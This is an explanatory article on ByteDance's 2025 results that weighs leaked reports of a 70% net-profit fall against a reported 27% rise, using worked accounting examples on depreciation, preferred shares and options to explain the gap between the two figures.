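# ByteDance's 2025 revenue growth, TikTok Shop and the cost of AI

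## ByteDance's businesses and the results reported in April 2026

ByteDance is a privately held internet company based in Beijing. Zhang Yiming founded it in 2012. It owns two short-video apps, Douyin in mainland China and TikTok abroad, and sells advertising and goods through both. It also builds AI models and pays for the chips and data centres they run on.

On 20 April 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance's revenue had grown fast in 2025 but its net profit had fallen by more than 70%, which they attributed to AI. An executive had disputed that explanation by the following day, and a report in September put 2025 net profit at $42 billion, which would be a rise. To judge whether growth covered the cost of AI, we first need to know what these figures measure and who supplied them.

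### How ByteDance earns money

ByteDance's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, and Douyin brought in the largest part. The revenue figure comes from 董's article *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which cites The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

ByteDance's domestic revenue, from mainland China, comes mainly from advertising, commerce and local services, according to *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a commentary from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Advertisers pay to place their videos in users' feeds. Merchants sell goods through videos, live broadcasts and product pages, and Douyin charges them a commission. Many of those merchants also buy advertising to attract viewers, so the advertising and commerce businesses overlap. Douyin also takes a commission on local services, which are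 deals at nearby restaurants, hotels and similar businesses.

All of this depends on how long people keep watching. According to the same commentary, ByteDance's apps account for 40% of the time that Chinese users spend in the country's 50 biggest apps, compared with 29% for those of its rival Tencent. The commentary argues that ByteDance's real business is attention rather than video, because an algorithm learns what will hold each viewer and the company sells the resulting hours.

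The commentary also reports that the value of goods sold through Douyin rose by close to 30% in 2025, and that of local services by 50%. The author infers from these figures that advertising revenue grew by 10% to 20%. That estimate deserves some caution because it compares growth in the value of sales with growth in revenue, and these can move quite differently.

TikTok earns money in much the same way, by selling advertising and taking a share of the virtual gifts that viewers buy for live-stream hosts. It also runs TikTok Shop, a shopping service inside the app. The service opened in 2021 and operates in 17 markets, according to Xiao's story for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, *TikTok Shop GMV nears $100 billion in 2025, sources say*. Unnamed people told Xiao that about 400 million customers bought close to $100 billion of goods there in 2025, which would make TikTok Shop the fifth-largest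 online marketplace, behind Amazon, Walmart, Shopee (the Southeast Asian leader) and eBay.

After a long dispute over TikTok's ownership in the United States, ByteDance sold 80% of the app's American data-security business to a joint venture under American control in January 2026. As 董 explains, ByteDance kept the company that runs TikTok's American advertising and shopping business. The sale came too late to affect the 2025 results.

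The AI business is newer. Its best-known product is Doubao, an assistant that ranks among the most popular AI apps on Chinese phones and has an international version called Dola. ByteDance also makes Seedance, a model that generates video. Companies can rent these models and ordinary computing services from ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine (凤凰网科技, *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*, 2026). Most large Chinese developers let anyone download their models, but ByteDance keeps nearly all of its own closed, which steers business customers to its cloud. In June 2026 ByteDance added Doubao Work, an office assistant with paid subscriptions. The April reports don't include figures for what the AI business earns.

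ByteDance has been getting out of games. In March 2026 the Saudi company Savvy Games Group agreed to buy its games unit, Moonton, for more than $6 billion. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) presents the sale as a way to raise money while chip prices climb.

### The figures of 20 April 2026

Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, published the fullest set of numbers, and CnTechPost reported them in English the same day. In the table, GMV (gross merchandise value) is the total value of goods sold through a marketplace.

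| Measure | Reported result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Domestic revenue | up about 20% |
| Overseas revenue | up nearly 50% |
| Overseas share of total revenue | over 30%, from 25% in 2024 |
| TikTok Shop GMV | up nearly 70% |
| Net profit | down more than 70% |

The list includes no amounts of money. The dollar figures for 2025 profit that appeared that week were journalists' calculations. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, started from a 2024 net profit of $33 billion and arrived at about $9 billion. The South China Morning Post did the same calculation and got about $10 billion, according to Index.vn's *ByteDance's 2025 net income could fall by up to 70percent*. A fall of exactly 70% would leave $9.9 billion, so "more than 70%" means a profit below that, by an unknown amount. The $33 billion figure also came from a press report, since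 ByteDance had published no accounts for 2024 either.

The rows also measure different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another. An invented shop helps to keep them apart.

Suppose Mara runs a craft shop that sells local potters' work. Customers pay $100,000 for pots over a year, which is her GMV. Most of that goes to the potters, but Mara keeps a 10% commission, or $10,000. The potters also pay her $5,000 to display their best pieces in the window, which is a form of advertising. Her revenue is therefore $15,000. The take rate is revenue divided by GMV, so hers is 10% counting only the commission and 15% counting the window fees too.

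Rent and wages cost Mara $9,000. In January she also spent $10,000 on shelves and lighting that should last five years. Spending on things that stay useful for years is called capital expenditure. Accountants spread the $10,000 over the five years, deducting $2,000 from profit each year, and that yearly charge is called depreciation. Before tax, Mara's profit is $15,000 less $9,000 less $2,000, or $4,000. Her bank balance fell by $4,000, though, because she paid the full $10,000 at once.

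If the potters sell $170,000 of pots in the second year, a rise of 70%, but Mara has cut her commission to 6% to attract them, she earns $10,200 in commission, barely more than before. Similarly, ByteDance's revenue from TikTok Shop may have grown by more or less than the 70% growth in TikTok Shop's GMV, depending on what happened to commissions and merchants' advertising.

ByteDance pays for chips and data centres early, but their cost reduces profit over several years, as with Mara's shelves. Its researchers' salaries, like her wages, reduce profit straight away. A phrase such as "AI spending" can cover both, so it is hard to judge from the April reports alone how much such spending could have reduced profit.

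### Where the figures came from

None of the outlets named a source. The technology and business site 36Kr credited "sources familiar with the matter". Cheng's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount* brought that story to English readers. 36Kr asked a ByteDance representative about the numbers but had received no answer when it published. Yang's article for Jiemian, *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, cites "a person familiar with the matter". Yang also got no response.

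The business news service Yicai cited more than one source in a news flash stamped 14:17 (Yicai, 2026), but only one in the longer article by Lv. Caixin, a business magazine with a strong reputation for reporting, followed at 19:22, citing "sources with knowledge of the matter".

Yicai was not the first to report the results, although it wrote in its news flash that the sources had spoken to it that day. The state-run China Daily reported the same five results in *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending* (Li, 2026), which is stamped 13:52, and credited them only to "domestic media reports". At least one Chinese outlet must therefore have published them earlier.

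The near-identical numbers from five newsrooms are probably not strong confirmation. If each newsroom had found its own source, their reports would likely vary more, with one giving profit in yuan, for example, or another a more exact growth rate. But all five give the same measures with the same rounding. TechNode, summarising Jiemian's Chinese story, and CnTechPost, summarising Securities Times, also use almost the same words to describe TikTok Shop as the main driver of the rising overseas share, and both date the heavy AI spending to the third and fourth quarters.

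36Kr and Jiemian also give similar outlooks for 2026. 36Kr reported that ByteDance had recently told shareholders it would spend more on technology, and that the new American data-security venture would add to the pressure on its profit margin. Jiemian reported that shareholders were told of more technology spending and extra compliance costs abroad. It seems unlikely that two reporters would pair these points independently.

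The outlets most likely drew on one person or one document, perhaps something ByteDance had sent to its shareholders. Several people may instead have read the same document and each spoken to a different reporter. That would be better evidence that the document exists, but not that its contents are accurate. In either case, it is safer to count the reports of 20 April as one report that many outlets carried.

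Other reports repeated the figures without adding anything. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* credits them to mainland media. In the United States, Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) gives some of them and credits Chinese media reports.

Among these outlets, only Caixin reported that ByteDance released the figures itself. In *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026), it wrote that the company "disclosed the operational data for 2025 on Monday", which would make the numbers official. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) repeats the claim. But the next sentence of the first story credits unnamed sources for the overseas share, and Caixin would probably not have needed them if the company had just released its results. 36Kr and Jiemian got no response from ByteDance, TechNode wrote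 that the company did not comment, and Lv stated that it had not officially confirmed the figures. Caixin may have meant a disclosure to shareholders, or it may have used the word loosely. On balance, these accounts suggest that ByteDance made no public announcement.

Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, objected to how the press had explained the profit figure but did not call the figure false. His rebuttal was the closest thing to a confirmation of the figure.

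### Why the results come out in pieces

ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish regular accounts for the whole group, with notes that define each number, and it does not do so voluntarily. Public information about its finances comes from people who have seen the results, from investors and from the accounts of a few subsidiaries.

The group totals come from leaks. The Information attributes its figures to three people with knowledge of the results. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cited people who asked for anonymity "to discuss private financials" and reported that ByteDance had made a profit of about $40 billion in nine months and was heading for roughly $50 billion over the year. The April 2026 reports implied less than $10 billion for the same year. Leaked figures tend to lack the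 notes that would explain such a gap, and "profit" can refer to more than one accounting measure.

Investors are a second source of information. Accounts of what ByteDance told its shareholders suggest that they receive information the public does not. Outsiders can only estimate. Sacra's *ByteDance*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, puts 2025 revenue at $186 billion, $14 billion below the figure from The Information's sources.

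Subsidiaries' accounts are the firmest evidence, though they cover only part of the business. British companies must file accounts whoever owns them, and Companies House's public register entry *TIKTOK INFORMATION TECHNOLOGIES UK LIMITED* lists group accounts from TikTok's main British company for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Brussels Times' *TikTok's European division posts its first profit* (2026) reports that revenue in the 2025 accounts was $9.2 billion, about 46% more than the year before. The company, which serves users in Britain and the European Union, made almost $452 million before interest and tax, after an operating loss of $485 million in 2024. It credited online sales and streaming with part of the improvement.

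That 46% comes from a signed filing and is close to the leaked figure of nearly 50% for all overseas revenue, which is some reason to believe the leak. But 虎嗅网 puts ByteDance's overseas revenue at about $60 billion, and $9.2 billion is only about 15% of that (calculated from the two figures). The European accounts exclude Douyin, as well as America and Southeast Asia, where TikTok Shop is large.

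TikTok's Irish arm made a pre-tax loss of $203.4 million in 2025 because of currency movements, even though its revenue surged, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026).

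## Three readings of whether growth paid for the AI spending

The sources behind the April reports attributed the fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit to AI spending that outran the company's growth. Li Liang of Douyin Group replied that the business had earned more than the year before and that accounting items caused most of the fall. A third reading, which combines parts of both accounts, is that growth may have covered the cost of AI in 2025 because much of that cost had not yet been deducted from profit.

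Nobody disputes that revenue grew quickly. The disagreement is over how much AI cost that growth had to cover, and in which year.

### AI spending outran the growth

According to the April sources, ByteDance's revenue rose in 2025, but its AI costs rose by more and profit fell. They said the surge in AI costs came in the second half of the year. Securities Times, as summarized by CnTechPost, reported that AI spending in the third and fourth quarters had cut the group's net profit margin (net profit as a share of revenue). Yicai's sources also blamed AI spending in those two quarters.

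Lv's source said the AI spending went to computing power, infrastructure construction, and research and development. Yang's source mentioned AI chips, model development and the computing needed for training and inference. Training means building a model from data, and inference means running it whenever somebody uses it. A company can decide how much training to do, but the cost of inference for a popular assistant like Doubao rises with use, whether or not users pay. Semafor notes that Chinese technology companies have lately cared more about gaining users than about making money, and that AI firms promoted large Lunar New Year giveaways to get people to sign up.

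ByteDance designs some of the hardware itself. Lv mentions reports of liquid-cooled server cabinets that each support 64 to 128 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) and of a system for training models on tens of thousands of these chips at once.

Talent is also expensive, and pay reduces profit straight away, unlike the cost of chips. ByteDance's recruits include Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, and Guo Daya, a leading researcher behind DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Index.vn. Rivals have been hiring from ByteDance too. In April 2026 the Chinese technology news site DoNews carried a report that more than 70 people had left the company's Seed AI team in about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. In the fourth quarter of 2025 ByteDance began a trial of virtual shares tied to its Doubao business to attract and keep people who work on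 large language models. It had granted the shares at $10 each and set a price of $13.08 for its first buyback, CnTechPost reports.

Lv's source described investment in computing power as an important ticket to the endgame of AI. On this argument, the lost profit was a deliberate choice and not a failure, because a company that stops spending will drop out of the contest. The source also said ByteDance needs new, fast-growing businesses to offset a "computing power deficit", a vague phrase that seems to mean the gap between what AI costs the company and what it brings in so far. The source attributed this deficit to the pressure to retain staff, higher computing costs and changes in the technology itself.

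ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told a company-wide meeting at the start of 2026 that AI was a bigger opportunity than the personal computer or the web. If he is right, the opportunity is worth a year or two of low profit. ByteDance would also find it hard to hold back while others spend. Yang notes that big American technology companies each spent more than $70 billion on AI in 2025, more than any single Chinese company, and cites analysts who think China's internet firms are accepting weaker returns for now in order to compete.

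ByteDance's reported warning to shareholders that it would spend still more on technology in 2026 fits this account. A company that had overspent by mistake would probably have promised restraint. Yang adds, citing other media, that capital expenditure would keep rising and that more than half of it would go on AI processors and related infrastructure.

### The business earned more, and accounting explains the fall

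Li Liang answered in an online post within about a day. According to The Standard, he wrote that the figure for the fall followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that listed companies in many countries use. Net profit under those rules reflected ByteDance's growing investment in new businesses, but also changes in its preferred shares and costs related to options. Without those share changes and option costs, he said, revenue and profit had both grown over the year. Li accepted that the operating margin had fallen in the second half, which he attributed to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business and more investment in new businesses. He said the margin had fallen less steeply than the reports suggested.

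Preferred shares give investors special rights. Under IFRS, these shares can count as a debt that grows when the company's valuation rises. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Companies often give employees options as part of their pay, and accountants count them as a cost even though the company pays no cash when it grants them.

Li's remark about the operating margin is separate from his remark about net profit. Operating profit is what a company makes from running its business, before financing items and tax. A revaluation of preferred shares normally leaves it unchanged, but higher spending on AI staff and computing reduces it. So Li was conceding that new businesses had made ByteDance somewhat less profitable, while denying that they had reduced its profit by anything close to 70%.

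Accounts of the post differ on how much Li conceded. In Caixin's version, the fall came mainly from preferred shares and options, which did not reflect the company's actual operations. In The Standard's version, he listed investment in new businesses alongside the two accounting items and did not say which mattered most. Index.vn, relaying the South China Morning Post, mentions only employee options and quotes Li saying that the IFRS figure "does not fully reflect the core operating performance". None of the three gives an amount for any item or reports that Li named AI. He spoke of new or emerging businesses, which presumably include AI but may include other things.

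Something similar happened in 2020, when ByteDance's revenue more than doubled to $34.3 billion but it made a net loss of $45 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *據報字節跳動去年總收入343億美元 按年增111%*, a story from the Hong Kong financial news service 阿思達克. The operating loss that year was $2.1 billion, part of which came from paying employees in shares. Most of the net loss came from an accounting adjustment, because the company's convertible preferred shares had risen in value, so the net loss was a poor measure of how the business was doing. The Information reported in June 2021 that ByteDance said its auditors worked to IFRS, so the rules Li referred to were not new to the company.

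Bloomberg's report of about $40 billion in profit over nine months, already above ByteDance's internal target for the whole year, also supports Li's case. If the April figure of less than $9.9 billion used the same measure, the two reports together imply a loss of more than $30 billion in the final quarter. It is hard to see how AI costs could cause such a loss in three months, but a revaluation of preferred shares caused one of about that size in 2020. The 2025 profit of $42 billion, up 27%, that The Information's sources gave in September also supports Li's case.

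As an executive, Li has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but he probably had better access to the accounts than most outsiders. He is also willing to deny stories he thinks are false. In May 2026, according to DoNews, he flatly denied a rumour that he had likened short videos to pig feed, but he made no such denial of the 70% fall.

### Growth covered 2025, but much of the bill comes later

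This view is an inference from how accountants treat capital expenditure and from the results for the first half of 2026. No single person or outlet represents it.

As an invented example, suppose ByteDance bought $10 billion of servers on 1 October 2025 and expected them to last five years. Depreciation would be $2 billion a year, but only three months of it would fall in 2025, so the purchase would reduce that year's profit by $0.5 billion. If the company bought another $10 billion of servers in October 2026, depreciation on the two purchases would be $2.5 billion in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, even though annual spending had not risen.

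Growth could easily have covered the first of those charges, so ByteDance could have reported a record profit for 2025 even after paying out $10 billion in cash. If something like this happened, the April sources were right that spending surged late in the year, and Li was right that profit grew excluding the accounting items, but both would have left out the charges still to come.

This reading holds only if much of the money went on long-lasting assets, but the April sources mentioned research and development as well as chips. Li's admission about the second-half operating margin suggests that some of the cost had already reduced profit.

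The results since then roughly fit the view that the rest was still to come. According to the September figures, ByteDance's revenue grew by 29% in 2025 to $200 billion and its net profit by 27% to $42 billion, which works out to a net margin of 21%. The Chinese news outlet The Paper puts the margin at 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for 2025 (its story is carried by 东方财富网 as *字节跳动被曝上半年因AI投资致净利同比下滑 净利润率降至16.7%*, 2026). If the calculated 21% is right, the margin held steady through the spending surge of late 2025 and fell afterwards.

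Revenue in the first half of 2026 grew slightly faster than in the previous two years, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary, *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, so weak sales do not explain the fall in profit. TechNode's *ByteDance's first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion amid higher AI spending* (2026) attributes much of the revenue increase to TikTok's advertising and e-commerce. The Information's sources blamed the fall in profit on investment in AI. Some of that investment was new in 2026, so the fall can't all be a delayed cost of AI spending in 2025.

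ByteDance has also needed outside money. It recently took out a bank loan of about $30 billion, its largest ever, and 董 expects some of it to go towards AI infrastructure. In May, DoNews carried a report that the company planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, partly out of its 2025 profit. Even if that profit covered every AI charge in 2025, it isn't spare money if it has to pay for chips in 2026. Growth at home has also slowed, which leaves TikTok to cover more of the cost. 虎嗅网 puts growth in the value of goods sold through Douyin at about 15% in the first half of 2026, roughly half the rate of the year before.

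The same argument has a more hopeful version, because income from AI may also arrive late. ByteDance will use the chips it bought in 2025 for several years, and they may bring in money from cloud customers, Doubao Work subscriptions and the Seedance video model. 董 reports that the company hopes Seedance will do so. Whether growth can cover the later charges therefore depends partly on businesses that barely existed in 2025.

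### Four questions that divide the readings

IFRS net profit fell by more than 70%, while the profit that The Information's sources reported rose by 27%. To judge whether growth paid for AI, it makes sense to leave out changes in the value of preferred shares, because they aren't a cost of running the business. It is harder to decide whether to leave out option costs. If ByteDance pays AI researchers partly in options, a profit figure that excludes those costs also leaves out part of the cost of AI.

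Whether growth could cover the AI spending also depends on how much revenue grew, and the available totals for 2025 differ by $14 billion. If 2024 revenue was about $155 billion, as the September figures imply, each percentage point of growth added about $1.6 billion.

The April reports treat TikTok Shop as the main driver of growth abroad, but the growth they cite as evidence is in GMV, not revenue. TikTok's ordinary advertising may have contributed more of the revenue. TikTok Shop's share of the growth affects how long the growth is likely to last and how much of it ByteDance could spend on chips.

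The hardest thing to establish is how much of the AI cost fell in each year. For AI alone to have cut profit from $33 billion to below $9.9 billion, AI charges against profit would have had to rise by more than $23 billion in a single year, plus enough to offset any extra profit from growth. If most of the money went on servers whose cost is spread over five years, ByteDance would have had to spend several times that amount.

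## Why 2025 net profit is reported both as down 70% and as up 27%

The $33 billion profit reported for 2024 and the 70% fall reported for 2025 probably refer to different kinds of profit. The two figures came from separate sets of leaks, and journalists combined them to get a fall to less than $9.9 billion. That calculation works only if both figures refer to the same kind of profit.

The $33 billion profit figure dates from April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drives ByteDance’s 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025) attributes it to unnamed people who knew the 2024 numbers. A longer version, The Herald's *TikTok drives ByteDance’s 29pc growth*, adds that The Information reported the results first. Three more figures followed over the next year and a half.

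| Published | Outlet | Period | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bloomberg Law | 2024 | about $33 billion |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | first nine months of 2025 | about $40 billion, heading for about $50 billion over the year |
| April 2026 | several Chinese outlets | 2025 | down more than 70%, with no amount |
| September 2026 | The Information, relayed by 董 | 2025 | $42 billion, up 27% |

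### The $9 billion estimate

If profit rose 27% to $42 billion, it was about $33.1 billion in 2024 (42 divided by 1.27). That matches the 2024 figure The Information first reported, so its numbers for the two years form a single series. A profit of $33 billion on revenue of $155 billion is also a 21% margin, the same as 凤凰网科技 gives for 2024.

Profit in that series can't have both risen by 27% and fallen by 70% in the same year. Either one of the leaks was wrong, or the 70% fall belongs to a second series whose 2024 figure nobody has published. Li Liang's post suggests there is a second series, since he said that the 70% fall was calculated under IFRS and that profit grew if certain accounting items were excluded.

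If he was right, the estimates of $9 billion and $10 billion don't describe ByteDance's profit on any measure, because Lv and the South China Morning Post applied the percentage change from one series to the 2024 figure from the other. For example, if ByteDance's IFRS profit in 2024 were $25 billion, a fall of more than 70% would leave less than $7.5 billion, and if it were $40 billion, less than $12 billion.

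The profit in The Information's series appears to exclude changes in the value of preferred shares, though no outlet has defined it. Applying the reported 26% margin for 2023 to that year's revenue of nearly $120 billion gives a profit of about $31 billion. Profit then rose to $33 billion in 2024 and $42 billion in 2025, as we might expect from a large advertising business that is growing steadily. ByteDance's IFRS results have fluctuated much more.

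### How a higher valuation creates a loss

Mara's craft shop is an example of how a company can report a loss because investors think it is worth more.

Suppose Mara wants money to expand and sells preferred shares to an investor, Tomas, for $20,000. The shares represent 20% of the shop, so the shop is worth $100,000. After five years Tomas can demand his $20,000 back with interest. He can instead swap the shares for ordinary ones at any time and own 20% of the shop.

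Under International Accounting Standard 32, the IFRS rule that separates debt from owners' equity, a company has a debt if a contract obliges it to pay cash and it cannot refuse. This applies even if the contract uses the word "shares". Tomas can demand his money back, so Mara's accountant records a debt of $20,000.

The right to swap makes the debt grow. Another standard, IFRS 9, allows a company to record a contract like this at its fair value, which is roughly the price a willing buyer would pay for it that day. A year later, somebody buys a small stake in the shop at a price that values the whole business at $200,000. Tomas could swap his preferred shares for a fifth of the business, so they are now worth at least $40,000. The accountant raises the debt from $20,000 to $40,000 and deducts the $20,000 increase from the year's profit. Mara still earned $4,000 before tax from selling pots,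 but she now reports a loss of $16,000.

Mara hasn't paid anyone the $20,000. The charge reflects the rise in the shop's value, a fifth of which belongs to Tomas instead of her. That matters to Mara as an owner, but it doesn't measure whether the shop makes money. If the shop's value dropped again, the debt would shrink and the accountant would add the difference to profit. If she listed the shop on a stock exchange, Tomas's preferred shares would normally turn into ordinary shares. The debt would then become part of the owners' equity, and the yearly charges would stop.

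ByteDance isn't listed, so its preferred shares could still produce these charges. Without a daily market price, its accountants have to estimate their fair value, and recent sales of ByteDance shares are the obvious evidence.

### How options reduce profit

Options follow a different standard, IFRS 2, and usually cause less trouble. Say Mara gives her assistant an option to buy shares in the shop if the assistant stays for three years. The accountant estimates the option's value on the day Mara grants it, perhaps $3,000, and deducts $1,000 a year as a staff cost, though Mara pays no cash. The yearly charge stays at $1,000 even if the shop later doubles in value.

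The treatment changes if the company has to settle an award in cash. It then owes its employees a debt that rises with the share price, and it must re-estimate that debt at every reporting date until it pays. A jump in valuation therefore also adds to the cost of awards from earlier years. ByteDance buys back the virtual shares tied to its Doubao business for cash, so they probably work this way. It also regularly buys ordinary shares back from its staff, and depending on the terms, IFRS may require it to treat some of those awards as cash debts. Li's "option-related costs" could cover either kind.

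The accounts of Kuaishou, a listed Chinese short-video company that competes with Douyin, give some idea of how much options normally matter. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, which contains audited results, gives an IFRS profit of 18.6 billion yuan and an adjusted net profit of 20.6 billion yuan, which excludes employee share costs and changes in the value of Kuaishou's investments. The two profits differ by about 1.4% of revenue, and they rose over the year by 21.4% and 16.5% respectively.

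The same percentage of ByteDance's $200 billion in revenue would be about $2.8 billion. ByteDance may well pay its staff more generously in shares, especially its AI researchers, but even option costs several times that amount would explain only part of a gap of more than $30 billion. Most of the gap would have to come from the preferred shares.

### ByteDance in 2021 and Kuaishou in 2020

ByteDance has reported a larger gap before. Its net loss in 2020 was $45 billion, mostly from preferred shares. Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth* carries a Wall Street Journal account of a financial report that ByteDance sent to its employees in August 2022. The report shows a 2021 net loss of $84.9 billion on revenue of $61.7 billion, but an operating loss of only $7.15 billion. Changes in the market value of "convertible securities" added $75.6 billion. Together,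 these two items make up 97% of the net loss.

ByteDance had issued these securities, so when they rose in value, it owed their holders more and recorded a loss. The story's explanation, that an unrealized loss occurs when a security drops in value before its owner sells it, applies to the security's owner and not to ByteDance as the issuer.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* gets the direction right. It relays an explanation from the Chinese business publication LatePost, in which investors buy in at a valuation of $10 billion, the valuation rises to $50 billion, and the company records a "loss" of $40 billion. (This works only if the investors' shares represent the whole company. If they had bought a fifth of it, the loss would be $8 billion.)

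Fox Business reports that the value changes grew by more than 76% from 2020, while Pandaily reports that they shrank by more than 76%. Growth of 76% would put the 2020 charge at about $43 billion, which fits that year's net loss of $45 billion and operating loss of $2.1 billion. Pandaily must have reversed the comparison, because a fall of 76% would put the 2020 charge at about $315 billion, seven times the net loss.

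ByteDance made an operating profit in the first quarter of 2022 but had a net loss of $4.7 billion, compared with a net loss of $29.1 billion in the same quarter of 2021. Fox Business suggests that ByteDance may have adjusted its valuation as the Chinese government's crackdown hurt internet companies. A lower valuation may explain part of the improvement of more than $24 billion in the company's reported result.

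At Kuaishou, the two measures moved in opposite directions over the same period, as they seem to have done at ByteDance in 2025. Kuaishou listed in Hong Kong in February 2021, so its last quarter as a private company was the fourth quarter of 2020. The figures below are in billions of yuan and come from unaudited quarterly results on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filings site.

| Kuaishou | Q4 2020 | Q4 2021 | Change |
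|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 1.38 | 5.79 | about four times as large |
| IFRS net loss | 19.26 | 6.20 | 68% smaller |
| Adjusted net loss | 0.46 | 3.57 | nearly eight times as large |

Kuaishou was losing far more money than before, even though its IFRS result alone made the business look much improved. Kuaishou calculated its adjusted loss by removing employee share costs, changes in the value of its investments and "fair value changes of convertible redeemable preferred shares". The preferred shares were gone by the end of 2021, and the IFRS and adjusted results moved much closer together. By 2025 Kuaishou no longer listed preferred shares among its adjustments.

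These cases show that the accounting can produce a gap of this kind, and that it has already produced a much larger one at ByteDance than the 2025 figures require. They don't show that it happened again in 2025, which would require ByteDance's valuation to have risen a lot during the year.

### How much ByteDance's valuation rose

The evidence on this is mixed because the share price depended on who was buying. In March 2025 ByteDance offered its American staff $189.90 a share, up from about $181 six months earlier, which valued the company at about $312 billion, according to The Edge Malaysia's *TikTok owner ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US$312b valuation* (2025). In August it planned to offer employees $200.41, only 5.5% more. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025), a Reuters story, puts the new valuation at more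 than $330 billion and the earlier one at roughly $315 billion.

In November an outside investor, the venture firm Capital Today, outbid several others for a block of shares owned by Bank of China Group Investment. The price valued ByteDance at $480 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). That is 52% above the $315 billion valuation.

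Neither price is ideal. ByteDance sets the buyback price, and employees who want to sell have few other options, so that price may be low. The November price is closer to what accountants mean by fair value because it came from competitive bidding, and the auction took place only six weeks before the end of the year. But Bloomberg put the block's initial price at roughly $200 million, or less than 0.1% of the company's value. An investor eager to own a small stake may pay a price per share that nobody would pay for a fifth of the company.

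Large shareholders made their own estimates of ByteDance's value. *TikTok owner ByteDance on track for US$50b profit in 2025* (Wong and Lee, 2025), the full version of Bloomberg's December story, reports that SoftBank's Vision Fund had valued the company at more than $400 billion in 2024. The fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price later valued it at more than $410 billion and $450 billion, respectively. If ByteDance's accountants had also valued it at around $400 billion at the start of 2025, an increase to $480 billion would have added only $80 billion.

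### An illustrative calculation

This example assumes that preferred shares recorded at fair value make up 20% of ByteDance, an invented figure, and that the company's value rose from $315 billion to $480 billion in 2025. The charge against profit would be 20% of the $165 billion increase, or $33 billion. Subtracting that from The Information's profit figure of $42 billion leaves $9 billion, which is 73% less than the 2024 profit, also $33 billion.

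So one company could report profit up 27% on one measure and down 73% on the other, with no change in how much it earned or spent. The close match is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on the percentage used. The next table gives the charge for several combinations. The $15 billion column uses only the two buyback valuations.

| Preferred shares as part of the company | Value rises by $15 billion | Value rises by $80 billion | Value rises by $165 billion |
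|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $8 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 20% | $3 billion | $16 billion | $33 billion |
| 40% | $6 billion | $32 billion | $66 billion |
| 60% | $9 billion | $48 billion | $99 billion |

Reducing $42 billion to less than $9.9 billion would take a charge of just over $32 billion. A 20% holding would produce a charge that large if the valuation rose by $165 billion, as would a holding slightly above 40% if it rose by $80 billion. All the figures in the $15 billion column are far too small. If ByteDance's accountants relied on the buyback prices, then preferred shares can't explain the fall, which is a serious problem for Li's account.

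A large holding, by contrast, would not fit the reported fall in profit. Sacra puts international investors' stake at 60% of the company. If that were all preferred shares at fair value, and the accountants accepted a rise in ByteDance's valuation from $315 billion to $480 billion, the company would have reported a loss of $57 billion. The April sources would surely have called that a loss, not a fall in profit. The relevant holding could easily be smaller than 60%, because some early investors may hold ordinary shares and some preferred shares may have terms that keep them from being classed as debt.

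The $32 billion estimate of the gap between the two measures also depends on the unpublished IFRS profit for 2024. If a rising valuation had already reduced that year's IFRS profit to $27 billion, a further fall of more than 70% would leave less than $8.1 billion in 2025, and the gap would be about $34 billion. Option costs could explain part of it.

### Whether the explanation holds up

If the accounting explanation is right, the two leaks can both be accurate. It also explains why Li objected to the press's account of the fall without calling the 70% figure false, and it relies only on things that have already happened at ByteDance. If AI spending caused the whole fall instead, The Information's sources must be wrong about 2025 by more than $30 billion.

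The people who gave the $42 billion figure may have chosen the more flattering measure. People close to a company often talk about adjusted profit, which usually leaves out employee share costs. If they did so here, $42 billion is somewhat high, but including those costs wouldn't bring it anywhere near $9 billion.

Only ByteDance's accounts could confirm why the two figures differ. The note on preferred shares would give their value at the start and end of 2025, and the profit statement would give the option costs and the IFRS profit for both years. Without the accounts, an outsider can show that a charge large enough to explain the gap was possible, but can't measure it. The reported 70% fall could still partly reflect a mistake or a one-off item that nobody has mentioned.

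CapLight, a firm that tracks trading in private companies' shares, estimated ByteDance's value at $630 billion in September 2026, according to 董, $150 billion above the November 2025 price. Yet The Information's figure for profit in the first half of 2026 fell by only a single-digit percentage, to $20 billion. If that figure included preferred-share revaluations, we would expect a much bigger fall, unless most of the increase in value came after June. The higher valuation could also make ByteDance's next IFRS result look very bad for reasons that have little to do with AI.

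### Bloomberg's nine-month figure

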